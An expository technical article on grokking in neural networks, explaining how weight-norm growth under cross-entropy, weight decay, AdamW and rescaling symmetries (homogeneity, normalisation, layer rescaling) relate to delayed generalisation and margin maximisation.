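# Rescaling Directions in Neural Networks and Their Role in Grokking

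## Grokking, logits and the size of the weights

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, until it gives the right answers on a set of examples. Some adjustments don't change any of the answers. In many common architectures, increasing all of a classifier's weights in the same proportion scales up its scores for the different classes, but the same class still has the highest score. Training can make such changes for many steps because the loss function used for most classifiers keeps falling as the scores grow. A line of research that began in 2025 connects this growth with grokking, a sharp rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy has reached about 100%.

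### The phenomenon and its standard task

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, to complete tables of operations such as addition, division and the composition of permutations. They used a random share of each table for training and the rest for testing. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. In their best-known run, on division modulo 97 with half of the table for training, training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only near step 1,000,000.

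Most later work uses modular addition. The input is a pair (a, b) of whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is usually a prime, and the target is (a + b) mod p, the remainder after dividing the sum by p. With p = 113, for example, the pair (100, 50) has the target 37. There are p² pairs, or 12,769 for p = 113, so a training set with 30% of them has about 3,830 pairs.

Whether grokking appears depends largely on that share. With plentiful data, training and test accuracy rise together. Near the smallest share from which the network can still generalise, test accuracy rises long after training accuracy. On a table of permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that around a share of 25–30%, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. The time to fit the training set hardly changed.

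*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) clarified what happens during the delay by analysing a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the pairs. The network fitted the training set quickly but generalised only after about 10,000 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set, here a single step). The finished network represented each number as a set of angles and added the numbers by adding the angles. Nanda and colleagues could therefore measure how much of this mechanism was in place at any point in training. Most of it formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while test accuracy was still low. Test accuracy jumped afterwards, as the remains of the memorised solution disappeared. The sum of the squared weights fell throughout the formation of the mechanism and dropped steeply during the jump,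 which is one reason researchers came to suspect that the size of the weights plays a role in grokking.

Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, defines the memorisation time as the first step at which training accuracy reaches 0.99, and the grokking time as the first step at which test accuracy reaches 0.90. The grokking delay is the grokking time minus the memorisation time. In Truong's networks for p = 59, trained on 40% of the pairs, memorisation took about 175 to 200 steps and grokking took 3,675 in the baseline condition, so the delay made up nearly all of the time to generalise.

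Other papers use different thresholds for grokking. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, require a test accuracy of 0.95. Their transformers memorised within 250 steps and grokked between steps 6,500 and 21,000, with only the random seed differing between runs. The exact threshold probably matters little for questions about the weights. When Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, moved the test threshold from 0.8 to 0.95, their estimate of the size of the weights at grokking changed by less than 2%, because accuracy rises quickly at the transition while the weights change slowly.

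### Logits and the two loss functions

A network for addition modulo p classifies each input into one of p classes. It outputs p raw scores, called logits, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, so it is positive exactly when the prediction is right.

To train the network, one needs a number that says how bad its logits are. The usual choice, cross-entropy, begins by turning the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities with the softmax function:

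qₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The loss on an example is then −log q for the correct class, which is near zero when that class receives almost all the probability. Squared error is computed directly from the logits, without the softmax. It is the sum of the squared differences between the logits and their targets, which are 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Implementations often divide this sum by the number of classes, which doesn't affect anything below.

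Take three classes, of which the first is correct, and logits of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the cross-entropy is −log 0.665 = 0.408. The squared error is (2 − 1)² + 1² + 0² = 2. Now multiply all three logits by a common factor:

| Factor | Logits | Margin | Probability of correct class | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
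| 0.4 | 0.8, 0.4, 0 | 0.4 | 0.472 | 0.751 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.665 | 0.408 | 2 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 2 | 0.867 | 0.143 | 13 |
| 10 | 20, 10, 0 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 461 |

The prediction is the same in every row. Cross-entropy falls down the table and would keep falling for any larger factor, whereas squared error is lowest at a factor of 0.4 and rises steeply beyond it. A network trained with squared error therefore has a definite scale to settle at, but one trained with cross-entropy has none if it already classifies its examples correctly. If the second class had been correct, doubling the logits would have raised the cross-entropy from 1.41 to 2.14. Scaling up the logits is sure to lower the loss on every training example only after the network has fitted the whole training set, which is when the grokking delay begins.

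The gradient driving that growth shrinks as the logits get larger. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct logit is q − 1, which is −0.335 for the original logits and about −0.000045 when they are ten times as large. It never reaches zero in exact arithmetic, but on a computer it can, because of rounding error. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) named this error Softmax Collapse in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*.

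### How training moves the weights

Write θ for the list of all the weights and g for the gradient of the training loss, the vector of its derivatives with respect to each weight. Gradient descent repeats one step,

θ ← θ − ηg,

where the learning rate η sets how far each step goes. The weight norm ||θ||, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, measures the overall size of the network's weights. In the networks of Truong and colleagues with p = 59, it stood at about 55 at the moment of grokking.

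Weight decay adds a pull towards zero. In the form that Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, took up from work of the 1980s, each step also multiplies the weights by a number slightly below one:

θ ← (1 − λ)θ − ηg

The first term shrinks every weight by the same proportion, so on its own it shortens the weight vector without changing its direction. For plain gradient descent, adding a penalty of (λ/2η)||θ||² to the loss gives the same steps, and many papers on grokking describe weight decay as if it were such a penalty.

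The equivalence fails for Adam, the optimiser in most grokking experiments. Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, one pair of numbers for each weight, and moves the weight by η·m̂/(√v̂ + ε). The hats mark a correction for the first few steps, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the penalty's gradient enters m and v with the rest, the division by √v̂ scales it as well, and weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the others. Loshchilov and Hutter therefore took the shrinkage out of the averages and applied it to the weights directly. They called the result AdamW. The version in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw* carries out two updates at every step:

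1. θ ← θ − ηλθ
2. θ ← θ − η·m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

The first update multiplies the weight decay λ by the learning rate η, so a commonly reported weight decay of 1 removes only 0.1% of each weight per step when the learning rate is 0.001. If the loss gradient contributed nothing, the norm would take about 690 steps to halve. Raising the learning rate in PyTorch also strengthens the decay, unless the experimenter lowers λ in proportion. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) reports faster grokking when either the learning rate or the weight decay goes up, and points out that experiments which rescale the learning rate confound the two.

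After memorisation, the loss is almost flat and gradients are tiny, but Adam's steps stay large because dividing m̂ by √v̂ cancels the size of the gradient. This stops once √v̂ drops below ε. In small networks trained with squared error, Mehendale and Chopra found that √v̂ had dropped below ε late in training for at least 87% of the weights they examined, and that AdamW then behaved like gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of η/ε, or 100,000.

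### Why so late, and why often not at all

Two facts about grokking need explaining. The network generalises long after the training loss has become tiny, when one would expect learning to be over. On small training sets, it often fails to generalise unless the optimiser applies weight decay.

The evidence on weight decay is mixed. Power and colleagues left it out of their million-step run to show how late generalisation can begin. In their other experiments, weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most of the alternatives they tried. Nanda and colleagues found that their transformers took longer to grok with less weight decay, and never grokked without it or some other regularisation. Prieto and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, using cross-entropy and no weight decay. Test accuracy stayed at chance when they trained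 on 40% of the pairs, but began to rise on its own when they used larger shares.

Grokking depends less on weight decay when networks are trained with squared error. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) showed in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that a two-layer network could grok a modular arithmetic task without weight decay, while its weight norm increased. In Mehendale and Chopra's squared-error networks, raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 changed the grokking time only from about 12,700 to 13,400 steps. The dependence on weight decay is therefore strongest when cross-entropy is combined with scarce data, which an account of grokking should explain.

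Three explanations were in circulation before 2025:

- **Weight norm.** Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, proposed that networks generalise best within a "Goldilocks" range of weight norms, and that a network which starts or strays above that range fits its training data at once but must wait for weight decay to bring it down.
- **Circuit efficiency.** Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, described a competition between a memorising mechanism that forms fast and a generalising one that forms slowly but yields larger logits for the same norm, so that weight decay gradually favours the latter.
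- **Lazy-to-rich transition.** Kumar and colleagues argued that the network first fits the data almost as a linear model would, with the internal features it had at the start ("lazy" training), and generalises only when it later learns new features suited to the task ("rich" training).

Prieto and colleagues added movement along rescaling directions to the explanation of grokking. In their account, once the network has fitted the training set, the gradient points largely along a direction of naïve loss minimisation (NLM). Moving in this direction enlarges the logits without changing any prediction, and so delays the learning of the rule.

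These accounts overlap. Varma and colleagues already included both opposing forces in their theory, with cross-entropy pushing the logits up and weight decay pulling the weights down, and they wanted to explain which mechanism dominates under that balance. Kumar and colleagues reinterpreted the finding about the norm, arguing that training becomes lazy when the initial weights are large or when the network's output is multiplied by a constant, and that either change can lengthen the delay. Prieto and colleagues consider lazy training important, but say it does not explain why networks trained with cross-entropy so often need regularisation to leave the lazy phase. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) suggests that such accounts may describe one process at different levels of analysis. That seems right for some pairs, but it cannot settle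 whether the norm itself causes the delay or only changes alongside something that does.

Researchers still disagree about how weight norm affects delayed generalisation. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) noted that the two are widely observed to be correlated, but called the causal relationship unclear. A year later, Truong and colleagues reported that the norm sets the timescale of the delay, at least in networks where it also sets the size of the outputs. In October 2026, *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* still began by asking what determines the delay, and warned that similar learning curves can arise for different reasons.

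## Three ways to rescale weights without changing predictions

The role of the weight norm is hard to determine partly because the same change in the norm can have very different effects on a network. Multiplying every weight by the same factor often scales up the logits. Multiplying only weights that are followed by a normalisation layer leaves the logits unchanged. In many networks, enlarging one layer's weights and shrinking the next layer's can double the norm without changing the outputs. All three changes preserve the predicted classes, but only scaling all the weights together changes the loss.

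A small network serves as the example below. It has two layers and no biases, which are constants that a layer can add to its weighted sums. Its logits for an input x are

f(θ; x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x)

Here W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, and ReLU is an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Let W₁ have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), let W₂ have the rows (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and let the input be (1, 1). The hidden layer outputs (2, 1), and the logits are (4, 1, 0). If class one is correct, the cross-entropy is about 0.066. The squared weights sum to 10, so the weight norm is √10, or about 3.16.

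### Scaling all the weights

For any c > 0, ReLU(cz) = max(cz, 0) = c·max(z, 0) = c·ReLU(z). Multiplying both matrices by c therefore gives

cW₂ ReLU(cW₁x) = c² W₂ ReLU(W₁x)

Every layer contributes one factor of c, so a bias-free ReLU network with L layers multiplies its logits by c to the power L. In general, a network is positively homogeneous of degree L if

f(cθ; x) = c^L f(θ; x)

for all weights θ, all inputs x and all c > 0. A network with two hidden layers, like those of Prieto and colleagues, has three weight matrices. Without biases, doubling all its weights multiplies its logits by eight. The degree can differ from the number of layers: if a two-layer network squares the output of each ReLU, the degree is 3.

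The prediction therefore stays the same, and the margin grows by a factor of c^L. In the example, scaling every weight by √2 doubles the logits to (8, 2, 0). The norm rises to √20, or about 4.47, and the loss falls to about 0.003.

Setting c to 1/||θ|| in the definition and rearranging separates the size of the weights from their direction:

f(θ; x) = ||θ||^L f(θ/||θ||; x)

In a homogeneous network, the direction of the weight vector determines every prediction, and the norm only sets the scale of the logits. Neither radial growth nor the shrinking step of weight decay can therefore produce the jump in test accuracy at grokking on its own, because the jump requires the weight vector to change direction. If the norm affects when the jump happens, it does so by changing how training turns the weight vector.

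### Naïve loss minimisation

Prieto and colleagues define an NLM direction as a function d that assigns a displacement to each setting of the weights and meets two conditions:

1. ℒ(f(θ + d(θ); ·)) < ℒ(f(θ; ·))
2. f(θ + d(θ); x) = c·f(θ; x) for some c > 1 and every input x

ℒ is the total loss over the training set, so the first condition applies only to the training examples. The second applies to every possible input, so it rules out any displacement that changes any prediction.

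The weight vector itself gives such a direction once the network classifies every training example correctly. Take d(θ) = αθ for any α > 0. The new weights are (1 + α)θ, and by homogeneity the new logits are (1 + α)^L times the old ones, which satisfies the second condition. For the first, write the cross-entropy of an example with correct class y as

ℓ = log(1 + Σ exp(−(z_y − z_k)))

where the sum runs over all the other classes k. If the prediction is right, every difference z_y − z_k is positive. A factor above 1 enlarges each difference, which makes each exponential smaller and lowers the loss. This happens on every training example, so the total falls.

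If the network misclassifies even one training example, a small α may still lower the total loss, but a large enough α will raise it. The loss on that example eventually grows in proportion to the logits, while the losses on the others cannot fall below zero. With squared error, this rescaling can raise the loss even after the network has fit the training data.

A network that has only memorised its training data misclassifies most test examples, so scaling up its logits tends to lower the training loss and raise the test loss, even though test accuracy stays the same. Prieto and colleagues saw the losses change in this way when they plotted the path of plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) over both.

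A network usually has many NLM directions. In a bias-free ReLU network, multiplying the weights of just one layer by c also multiplies all the logits by c, but it changes the direction of the full weight vector. An update can therefore scale up the logits without being purely radial.

### Weights that feed a normalisation layer

A normalisation layer brings the numbers it receives to a standard scale. The usual kind subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ. Suppose the numbers are a = Wx and someone multiplies W by c > 0. Then a, μ and σ all grow by c, and

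(ca − cμ)/(cσ) = (a − μ)/σ

The normalised numbers stay the same, and so does everything the network computes from them. *AdamP* (2020), a paper on optimising such weights, calls them scale-invariant. Some transformers use RMS normalisation, a simpler kind that only divides by the root mean square. If the example network applied it after W₁, the hidden numbers (2, 1) would become about (1.26, 0.63). If W₁ were ten times as large, they would start as (20, 10) and still become about (1.26, 0.63).

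Which weights one can scale without changing predictions depends on which values are used to compute the mean and standard deviation. Batch normalisation computes them separately for each neuron, over the examples in a batch. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) points out that one can therefore scale a single neuron's incoming weights without changing its normalised output. Layer normalisation computes one mean and one standard deviation for each example, over all the neurons in a layer. Scaling the whole weight matrix then leaves the output unchanged, but scaling one neuron's weights changes its value relative to the others and so changes the output. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) derives the same restriction for RMS normalisation.

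Normalisation makes a layer's weights scale-invariant only if it comes after them; as Ba and colleagues note, normalising only the layer's input is not enough. Many transformers normalise the input to each block and then add the block's output to a running sum, the residual stream. Scaling up one block's output weights makes its contribution larger relative to the rest of the sum, and a later normalisation cannot undo that. *Neural Dimensional Analysis* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that the two terms of such a sum must scale alike. Multiplying the input embeddings and every block's output weights by the same factor scales the whole stream by that factor, which each normalisation then removes.

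In practice, the scale invariance from normalisation is only approximate when the layer's inputs are tiny, because implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Normalisation layers also usually multiply their result by learned gains, which are generally not scale-invariant because they come after the division. Scaling every parameter of a normalised network, including the gains and the output layer, can therefore still change its logits.

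Rescaling scale-invariant weights leaves the outputs exactly the same for every input, so it cannot by itself change test accuracy. Unlike uniform scaling of a homogeneous network, it also cannot change the loss, so it is not an NLM direction. It can still affect later training, because a step of a given length turns a longer weight vector by a smaller angle, so larger weights have a lower effective learning rate.

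### Layer rescaling

ReLU networks allow a similar change without any normalisation. Multiply W₁ by some α > 0 and divide W₂ by α:

(W₂/α) ReLU(αW₁x) = (W₂/α)·α·ReLU(W₁x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x)

The factor passes through the ReLU and cancels. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this transformation in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to criticise the popular theory that networks generalise well when the loss is flat around their final weights. They argued that common measures of flatness could not explain generalisation, because layer rescaling can make the loss much more sharply curved without changing the network's function, and hence its generalisation.

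The transformation also works on individual neurons. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the version with biases, which multiplies a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by α and divides its outgoing weights by α. Each hidden neuron can have its own factor, so a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons each has 400 independent rescalings. Attention layers in transformers allow a similar change because their scores depend on the product of a query matrix and a key matrix. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list the changes to this pair that leave attention unaffected. For example, one can multiply the query weights by 3 and divide the key weights by 3.

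Applied to the example with α = 3, layer rescaling multiplies the squared norm of W₁ by nine, from 5 to 45, and divides that of W₂ by nine, from 5 to about 0.56. The total is about 45.56, so the norm is 6.75:

| Weights | Norm | Logits | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.16 | 4, 1, 0 | 0.066 |
| All weights × √2 | 4.47 | 8, 2, 0 | 0.003 |
| W₁ × 3, W₂ ÷ 3 | 6.75 | 4, 1, 0 | 0.066 |

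The networks with the largest and smallest norms have the same logits. If training moved the weights from the bottom row of the table to the middle row, the norm would fall by a third while the logits doubled. A change in the norm therefore doesn't prove that the logits changed in the same direction.

Layer rescaling can raise the norm without limit, but it can lower it only to a minimum. The squared norm after rescaling by α is α²||W₁||² + ||W₂||²/α², which is smallest when the two rescaled layers have equal norms. The original weights in the example are already at that minimum. Any network with unequal layer norms can be rescaled to compute the same function with a smaller norm, so the norm is not a property of the function. This complicates any claim that networks generalise at a particular norm. Such a claim has to be about the networks that training produces, whose layer norms may stay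 nearly equal or drift apart in a regular way.

The logits can also change while the total norm stays fixed. In the bottom row, nearly all of the squared norm is in W₁, so shrinking W₁ by 1% allows W₂ to grow by about 62% with the total norm still at 6.75. This raises the logits by 60%, to (6.4, 1.6, 0). When the layers are balanced, the same trade-off does not raise the logits, because any small increase in one layer requires an equal proportional decrease in the other.

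Like scaling scale-invariant weights, layer rescaling leaves the outputs the same for every input, so it cannot by itself alter test accuracy. But Dinh and colleagues showed that it shrinks the gradient for the first layer by a factor of α and increases the gradient for the second by the same factor. With α = 3, a gradient-descent step moves the first layer's weights a third as far, and those weights are three times as large, so the change relative to their size is nine times smaller. In the second layer, the relative change is nine times larger. Adam cancels the size of the gradient, so its relative changes are only three times smaller in the first layer and three times larger in the second.

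*Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) shows how much this rescaling can affect learning. In one simulation, eight ReLU neurons were trained with squared error to reproduce a single target neuron's output on random inputs. They began with the same direction and equal shares of the output. When they also had the same balance between input and output weights, all eight learned the target direction and kept equal shares. Wang then gave one neuron a relatively large output weight and the other seven relatively small ones, without changing any neuron's initial contribution. The first neuron learned the target alone, and the contributions of the other seven vanished. Both networks ended with the same predictions.

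Wang proved that, for a single neuron, rescaling the weights can slow learning by an arbitrarily large factor. Let D be the absolute difference between the squared output weight and the squared norm of the input weights. When D is large, a neuron whose input weights dominate takes on the order of D² times as long to learn the target direction as one whose output weight dominates, even though both compute the same function at the start. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and infinitely small training steps, and the model shows nothing like a grokking delay. But the result shows that a change with no immediate effect on accuracy can greatly slow learning.

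### Where homogeneity fails

Most practical networks are not exactly homogeneous. Output biases are the simplest reason. In a two-layer network with an output bias b₂, multiplying all parameters by c turns the logits W₂h + b₂ into c²W₂h + cb₂, where h is the original output of the hidden layer. This changes the size of the bias relative to the other term. If the example network had the output bias (0, 0, 5), its logits would be (4, 1, 5), and it would predict class three. Scaling all its parameters by √2 would change the logits to about (8, 2, 7.07), and it would predict class one. Scaling all the parameters of a network with biases can therefore change its predictions and its test accuracy.

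Scaling the output bias faster than the weights fixes this. Multiplying the weights by √2 and the output bias by 2 gives the logits (8, 2, 10), exactly twice the old ones. Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022) generalized this idea in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*. A network is quasi-homogeneous if we can give each parameter θᵢ a rate λᵢ ≥ 0, with the rates not all zero, such that multiplying every θᵢ by e^(αλᵢ) multiplies the output by e^α, for every real α and every input. A homogeneous network of degree L is the special case in which every rate is 1/L. In the two-layer network with biases, the output bias has rate 1 and all other parameters have rate 1/2.

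Residual connections and normalisation layers fit the definition when some rates are zero. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. If the input is the raw data, it does not grow with the weights, so the layer's own contribution must not grow either. In an example from Kunin and colleagues with one such layer, the rates are 0 for the first layer's weights and 1 for the last layer's. For a network with normalisation before the final layer, the rates can be 1 for that layer's weights and bias and 0 for everything earlier.

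Once a quasi-homogeneous network has fitted its training set, moving its parameters at these rates is an NLM direction because it multiplies the logits by a factor above 1. As the logits grow, parameters with higher rates outgrow the rest, so this direction generally differs from the radial one, and the weights follow a curve instead of a straight line from the origin. Prieto and colleagues concentrated on homogeneous and approximately homogeneous networks and left a formal treatment of the quasi-homogeneous case to future work. In their experiments, however, gradients aligned with the weights similarly in networks with and without biases.

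Smooth activation functions need a different approach. GELU, a common replacement for ReLU, multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Doubling the input from 1 to 2 more than doubles the output, from 0.841 to 1.954. No choice of rates can correct this error, because it varies with the input. The error nearly disappears for large inputs, since GELU(5) and GELU(10) are almost exactly 5 and 10.

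Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, turned this observation into a definition of near-homogeneity. Differentiating f(cθ; x) = c^L f(θ; x) with respect to c at c = 1 gives Euler's identity,

⟨∇f(θ; x), θ⟩ = L·f(θ; x)

where the brackets stand for the dot product. This identity also determines how strongly the gradient pulls along the weights. In a near-homogeneous network of degree L, the two sides may differ, but the gap can grow no faster than ||θ||^(L−1), whereas the logits can grow like ||θ||^L. The definition also limits how fast the outputs and their gradients may grow. As the weights get larger, the network comes to resemble an exactly homogeneous one. The definition covers biases, GELU and most residual connections, but Cai and colleagues note that normalisation layers and softmax attention violate it.

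Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) studied transformers in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*. They call a network approximately homogeneous of degree k if, for weights above some norm and any c ≥ 1, f(cθ; x) differs from c^k f(θ; x) by at most exp(−d||θ||) for some constant d. They proved that a bias-free transformer has degree 1 without its classifier and degree 2 with a linear classifier. The degree does not increase with depth, because each normalisation layer resets it. When they scaled up the weights of randomly initialised transformers, the outputs settled into a fixed direction about equally fast with and without biases.

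This result applies to transformers with large weights, but the definition does not specify how large. At smaller norms, scaling up all the weights also increases the attention scores. Each attention head then concentrates on fewer positions, which changes what the network computes and possibly what it predicts. For the small transformers in grokking experiments, radial growth is therefore an NLM direction only to the extent that their attention patterns stay the same.

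Rescaling only the last layer avoids all these difficulties. Without an output bias, the logits are Vh(x), where V is the output matrix and h(x) is the output of the earlier layers. Multiplying V by 1 + α multiplies every logit by 1 + α, even if h contains biases, GELU, attention or normalisation. Once the network has fitted its training set, scaling V is an NLM direction. If there is an output bias, it has to be scaled by the same factor. Prieto and colleagues rely on this for networks that are not homogeneous as a whole, since the last layer was homogeneous in all their models.

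Scaling only the last layer's weights, V, moves the network partly along the full weight vector (radially) and partly perpendicular to it (tangentially). If V accounts for a tenth of the total squared norm and all the earlier weights are scale-invariant, removing the radial part would reduce the growth of the logits by only a tenth.

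## Why gradient descent keeps growing the weights after fitting the data

A network can have many rescaling directions, but whether training moves the weights along them depends on the part of the gradient that lies along the weight vector. In a homogeneous network, one can calculate that part from the logits alone. This explains why cross-entropy keeps enlarging the weights after the network has fitted its training set, and why squared error eventually stops doing so.

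### Radial and tangential parts

Any gradient g is the sum of a radial part, which lies along θ, and a tangential component perpendicular to θ:

g_rad = (⟨g, θ⟩/||θ||²)·θ

g_tan = g − g_rad

Their effects are easiest to separate in gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The weights then move continuously with velocity −g. Training time t is the sum of the learning rates, so 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 count as one unit of time. If θ̂ stands for θ/||θ||, the direction of the weights, then

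d||θ||/dt = −⟨g, θ⟩/||θ||

dθ̂/dt = −g_tan/||θ||

The radial component changes only the length of the weight vector, and the tangential component changes only its direction. In a homogeneous network, every change in accuracy therefore comes from the tangential component. Because the norm is in the second denominator, the same tangential gradient turns a longer vector more slowly. Real training takes finite steps, so by Pythagoras' theorem a purely tangential step also lengthens the vector, but only slightly when the learning rate is small.

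### The growth rate under cross-entropy

Take the training loss to be the average cross-entropy over the training examples. For one example, the derivative of the loss with respect to logit zₖ is qₖ − 1 if k is the correct class y, and qₖ otherwise. Euler's identity gives ⟨∇zₖ, θ⟩ = L·zₖ in a network of degree L. By the chain rule, the dot product of the example's gradient with the weights is therefore

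L·(Σₖ qₖzₖ − z_y)

Half the squared norm changes at the rate ⟨θ, dθ/dt⟩ = −⟨θ, g⟩, so

d/dt (½||θ||²) = L × the average of (z_y − Σₖ qₖzₖ)

The bracketed term is the correct logit minus the softmax-weighted mean of all the logits. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, derived the corresponding formula for two-class problems with an exponential loss.

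The two-layer example network has degree 2 and logits (4, 1, 0), with the first class correct. The probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the weighted mean logit is 3.79, which is 0.21 below the correct logit. Multiplying this gap by the degree gives the growth rate of half the squared norm of the weights, which is currently 5 and grows at about 2 × 0.21 = 0.42 per unit of time.

The bracket can be rewritten as Σₖ qₖ(z_y − zₖ), which makes its sign easier to see. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, all these differences are positive for k ≠ y, and every example pushes the weights outward. Before that, some examples can push outward while others push inward. With logits (2, 1, 0), the bracket is 0.42 if the first class is correct and −0.58 if the second is. A misclassified example can still push outward if its correct logit is close enough to the largest, because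 the weighted mean also lies below the largest logit. The average over examples may therefore turn positive before training accuracy reaches 100%.

At the start of training, the logits usually bear no relation to the labels, so the correct logit on average equals the plain mean of the logits. The softmax-weighted mean is higher because it gives larger logits more weight. Gradient descent on cross-entropy therefore shrinks the weights slightly at first, then grows them as the network fits its data.

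Under gradient flow, the squared norms of all layers grow at the same rate, as *Theory III* (2019) notes for an exponential loss. This is because a bias-free ReLU network is homogeneous of degree 1 in each layer's weights, so the same calculation for a single layer gives the average bracket without the factor L. Gradient flow therefore preserves the difference between any two layers' squared norms and cannot drift along a layer rescaling. If two layers start with different norms, the ratio of their norms moves toward 1 as both grow. Adam does not preserve the difference because it scales each weight's step separately.

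### Why the direction of the weights changes more slowly too

Growth of the weights is harmful only because larger weights produce larger margins, which shrink the entire gradient, including its tangential component. The table gives the radial and tangential components for the example network after all its weights are multiplied by a common factor. The last column is the tangential component divided by the weight norm, which is the rate at which the weight vector turns, in radians per unit of time.

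| Weights | Norm | Margin | Radial part | Tangential component | Turning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.16 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.072 |
| All × √2 | 4.47 | 6 | 0.0078 | 0.015 | 0.0034 |
| All × 2 | 6.32 | 12 | 0.000024 | 0.000050 | 0.0000079 |

Doubling the weights makes the vector turn about 9,000 times more slowly.

The gradient shrinks at large margins because of the softmax. Every term of the gradient contains either qₖ for a wrong class or 1 − q_y for the correct class, and at large margins these factors are at most about exp(−margin) times the number of wrong classes. The other factor, the gradient of a logit, grows with the norm only as ||θ||^(L−1), too slowly to offset the exponential decline. The small factors multiply both the radial and tangential parts of the gradient, so the two parts shrink together. On a real training set, margins differ between examples, and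 the examples with the smallest margins contribute most of the remaining gradient.

Some of the remaining turning is not useful. For example, enlarging only the last layer has a tangential component, as the previous section showed, but changes no predictions. The turning rate is therefore an upper limit on how fast the network can approach a better solution.

Radial growth could lengthen the grokking delay because the weights need to turn towards a solution that generalises, and growth in their size removes the gradient that would turn them. Adam counteracts much of this effect by dividing its updates by the size of recent gradients. Prieto and colleagues corrected SGD in a similar way, dividing the learning rate by the norm of the gradient at every step. This reproduced the pattern they had found with AdamW and no weight decay, in which test accuracy began to rise before Softmax Collapse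 stopped it.

### Margin maximisation

Lyu and Li proved that, with enough continued training on cross-entropy, the remaining tangential movement improves the network in a definite sense. They assume that the network is homogeneous, that the loss has an exponential tail, as cross-entropy does, and that the summed training loss at some point falls below a threshold that guarantees correct predictions. For cross-entropy, the threshold can be log 2, because if the sum is below log 2, the loss on each example is too, and each correct class has a probability above one half.

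The central quantity is the normalised margin, which is the smallest margin on the training set divided by ||θ||^L. Scaling all the weights by c multiplies both the smallest margin and ||θ||^L by c^L, so the normalised margin depends only on the direction of the weights. It measures how confidently the network would classify the hardest training example if its weights were rescaled to norm one.

Lyu and Li showed that a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases after the loss has crossed the threshold. For the exponential loss ℒ, summed over N examples, this version is log(1/ℒ)/||θ||^L. It differs from the true normalised margin by at most log N/||θ||^L, which vanishes as the weights grow. Purely radial growth leaves the normalised margin where it is, so any gain has to come from turning. Their key inequality makes the relation exact. If γ is the smoothed margin, then

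d log γ / d log||θ|| ≥ L·(||g_tan||/||g_rad||)²

The more the gradient points sideways, the more the normalised margin rises for a given proportional growth in the norm. The normalised margin is bounded, but the norm grows without limit, so the ratio on the right cannot stay above any fixed positive value forever. Over long stretches of training, the gradient must therefore lie more and more along the weights.

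The theorem also shows that any direction the weights approach again and again as training continues satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Solving this problem is equivalent to finding the direction with the largest normalised margin. Every solution satisfies the KKT conditions, but in deep networks other weights can satisfy them too, so training may end in a direction whose normalised margin is well below the best possible.

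Lyu and Li did not prove that the weights settle on a single direction, and they built a smooth homogeneous function for which the direction circles forever. *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (2020), by Ji and Telgarsky, proved that the weights converge to one direction for a broad class of homogeneous networks, including those with ReLU. These theorems hold for gradient flow. Lyu and Li also covered ordinary gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, but only for smooth networks, which excludes ReLU.

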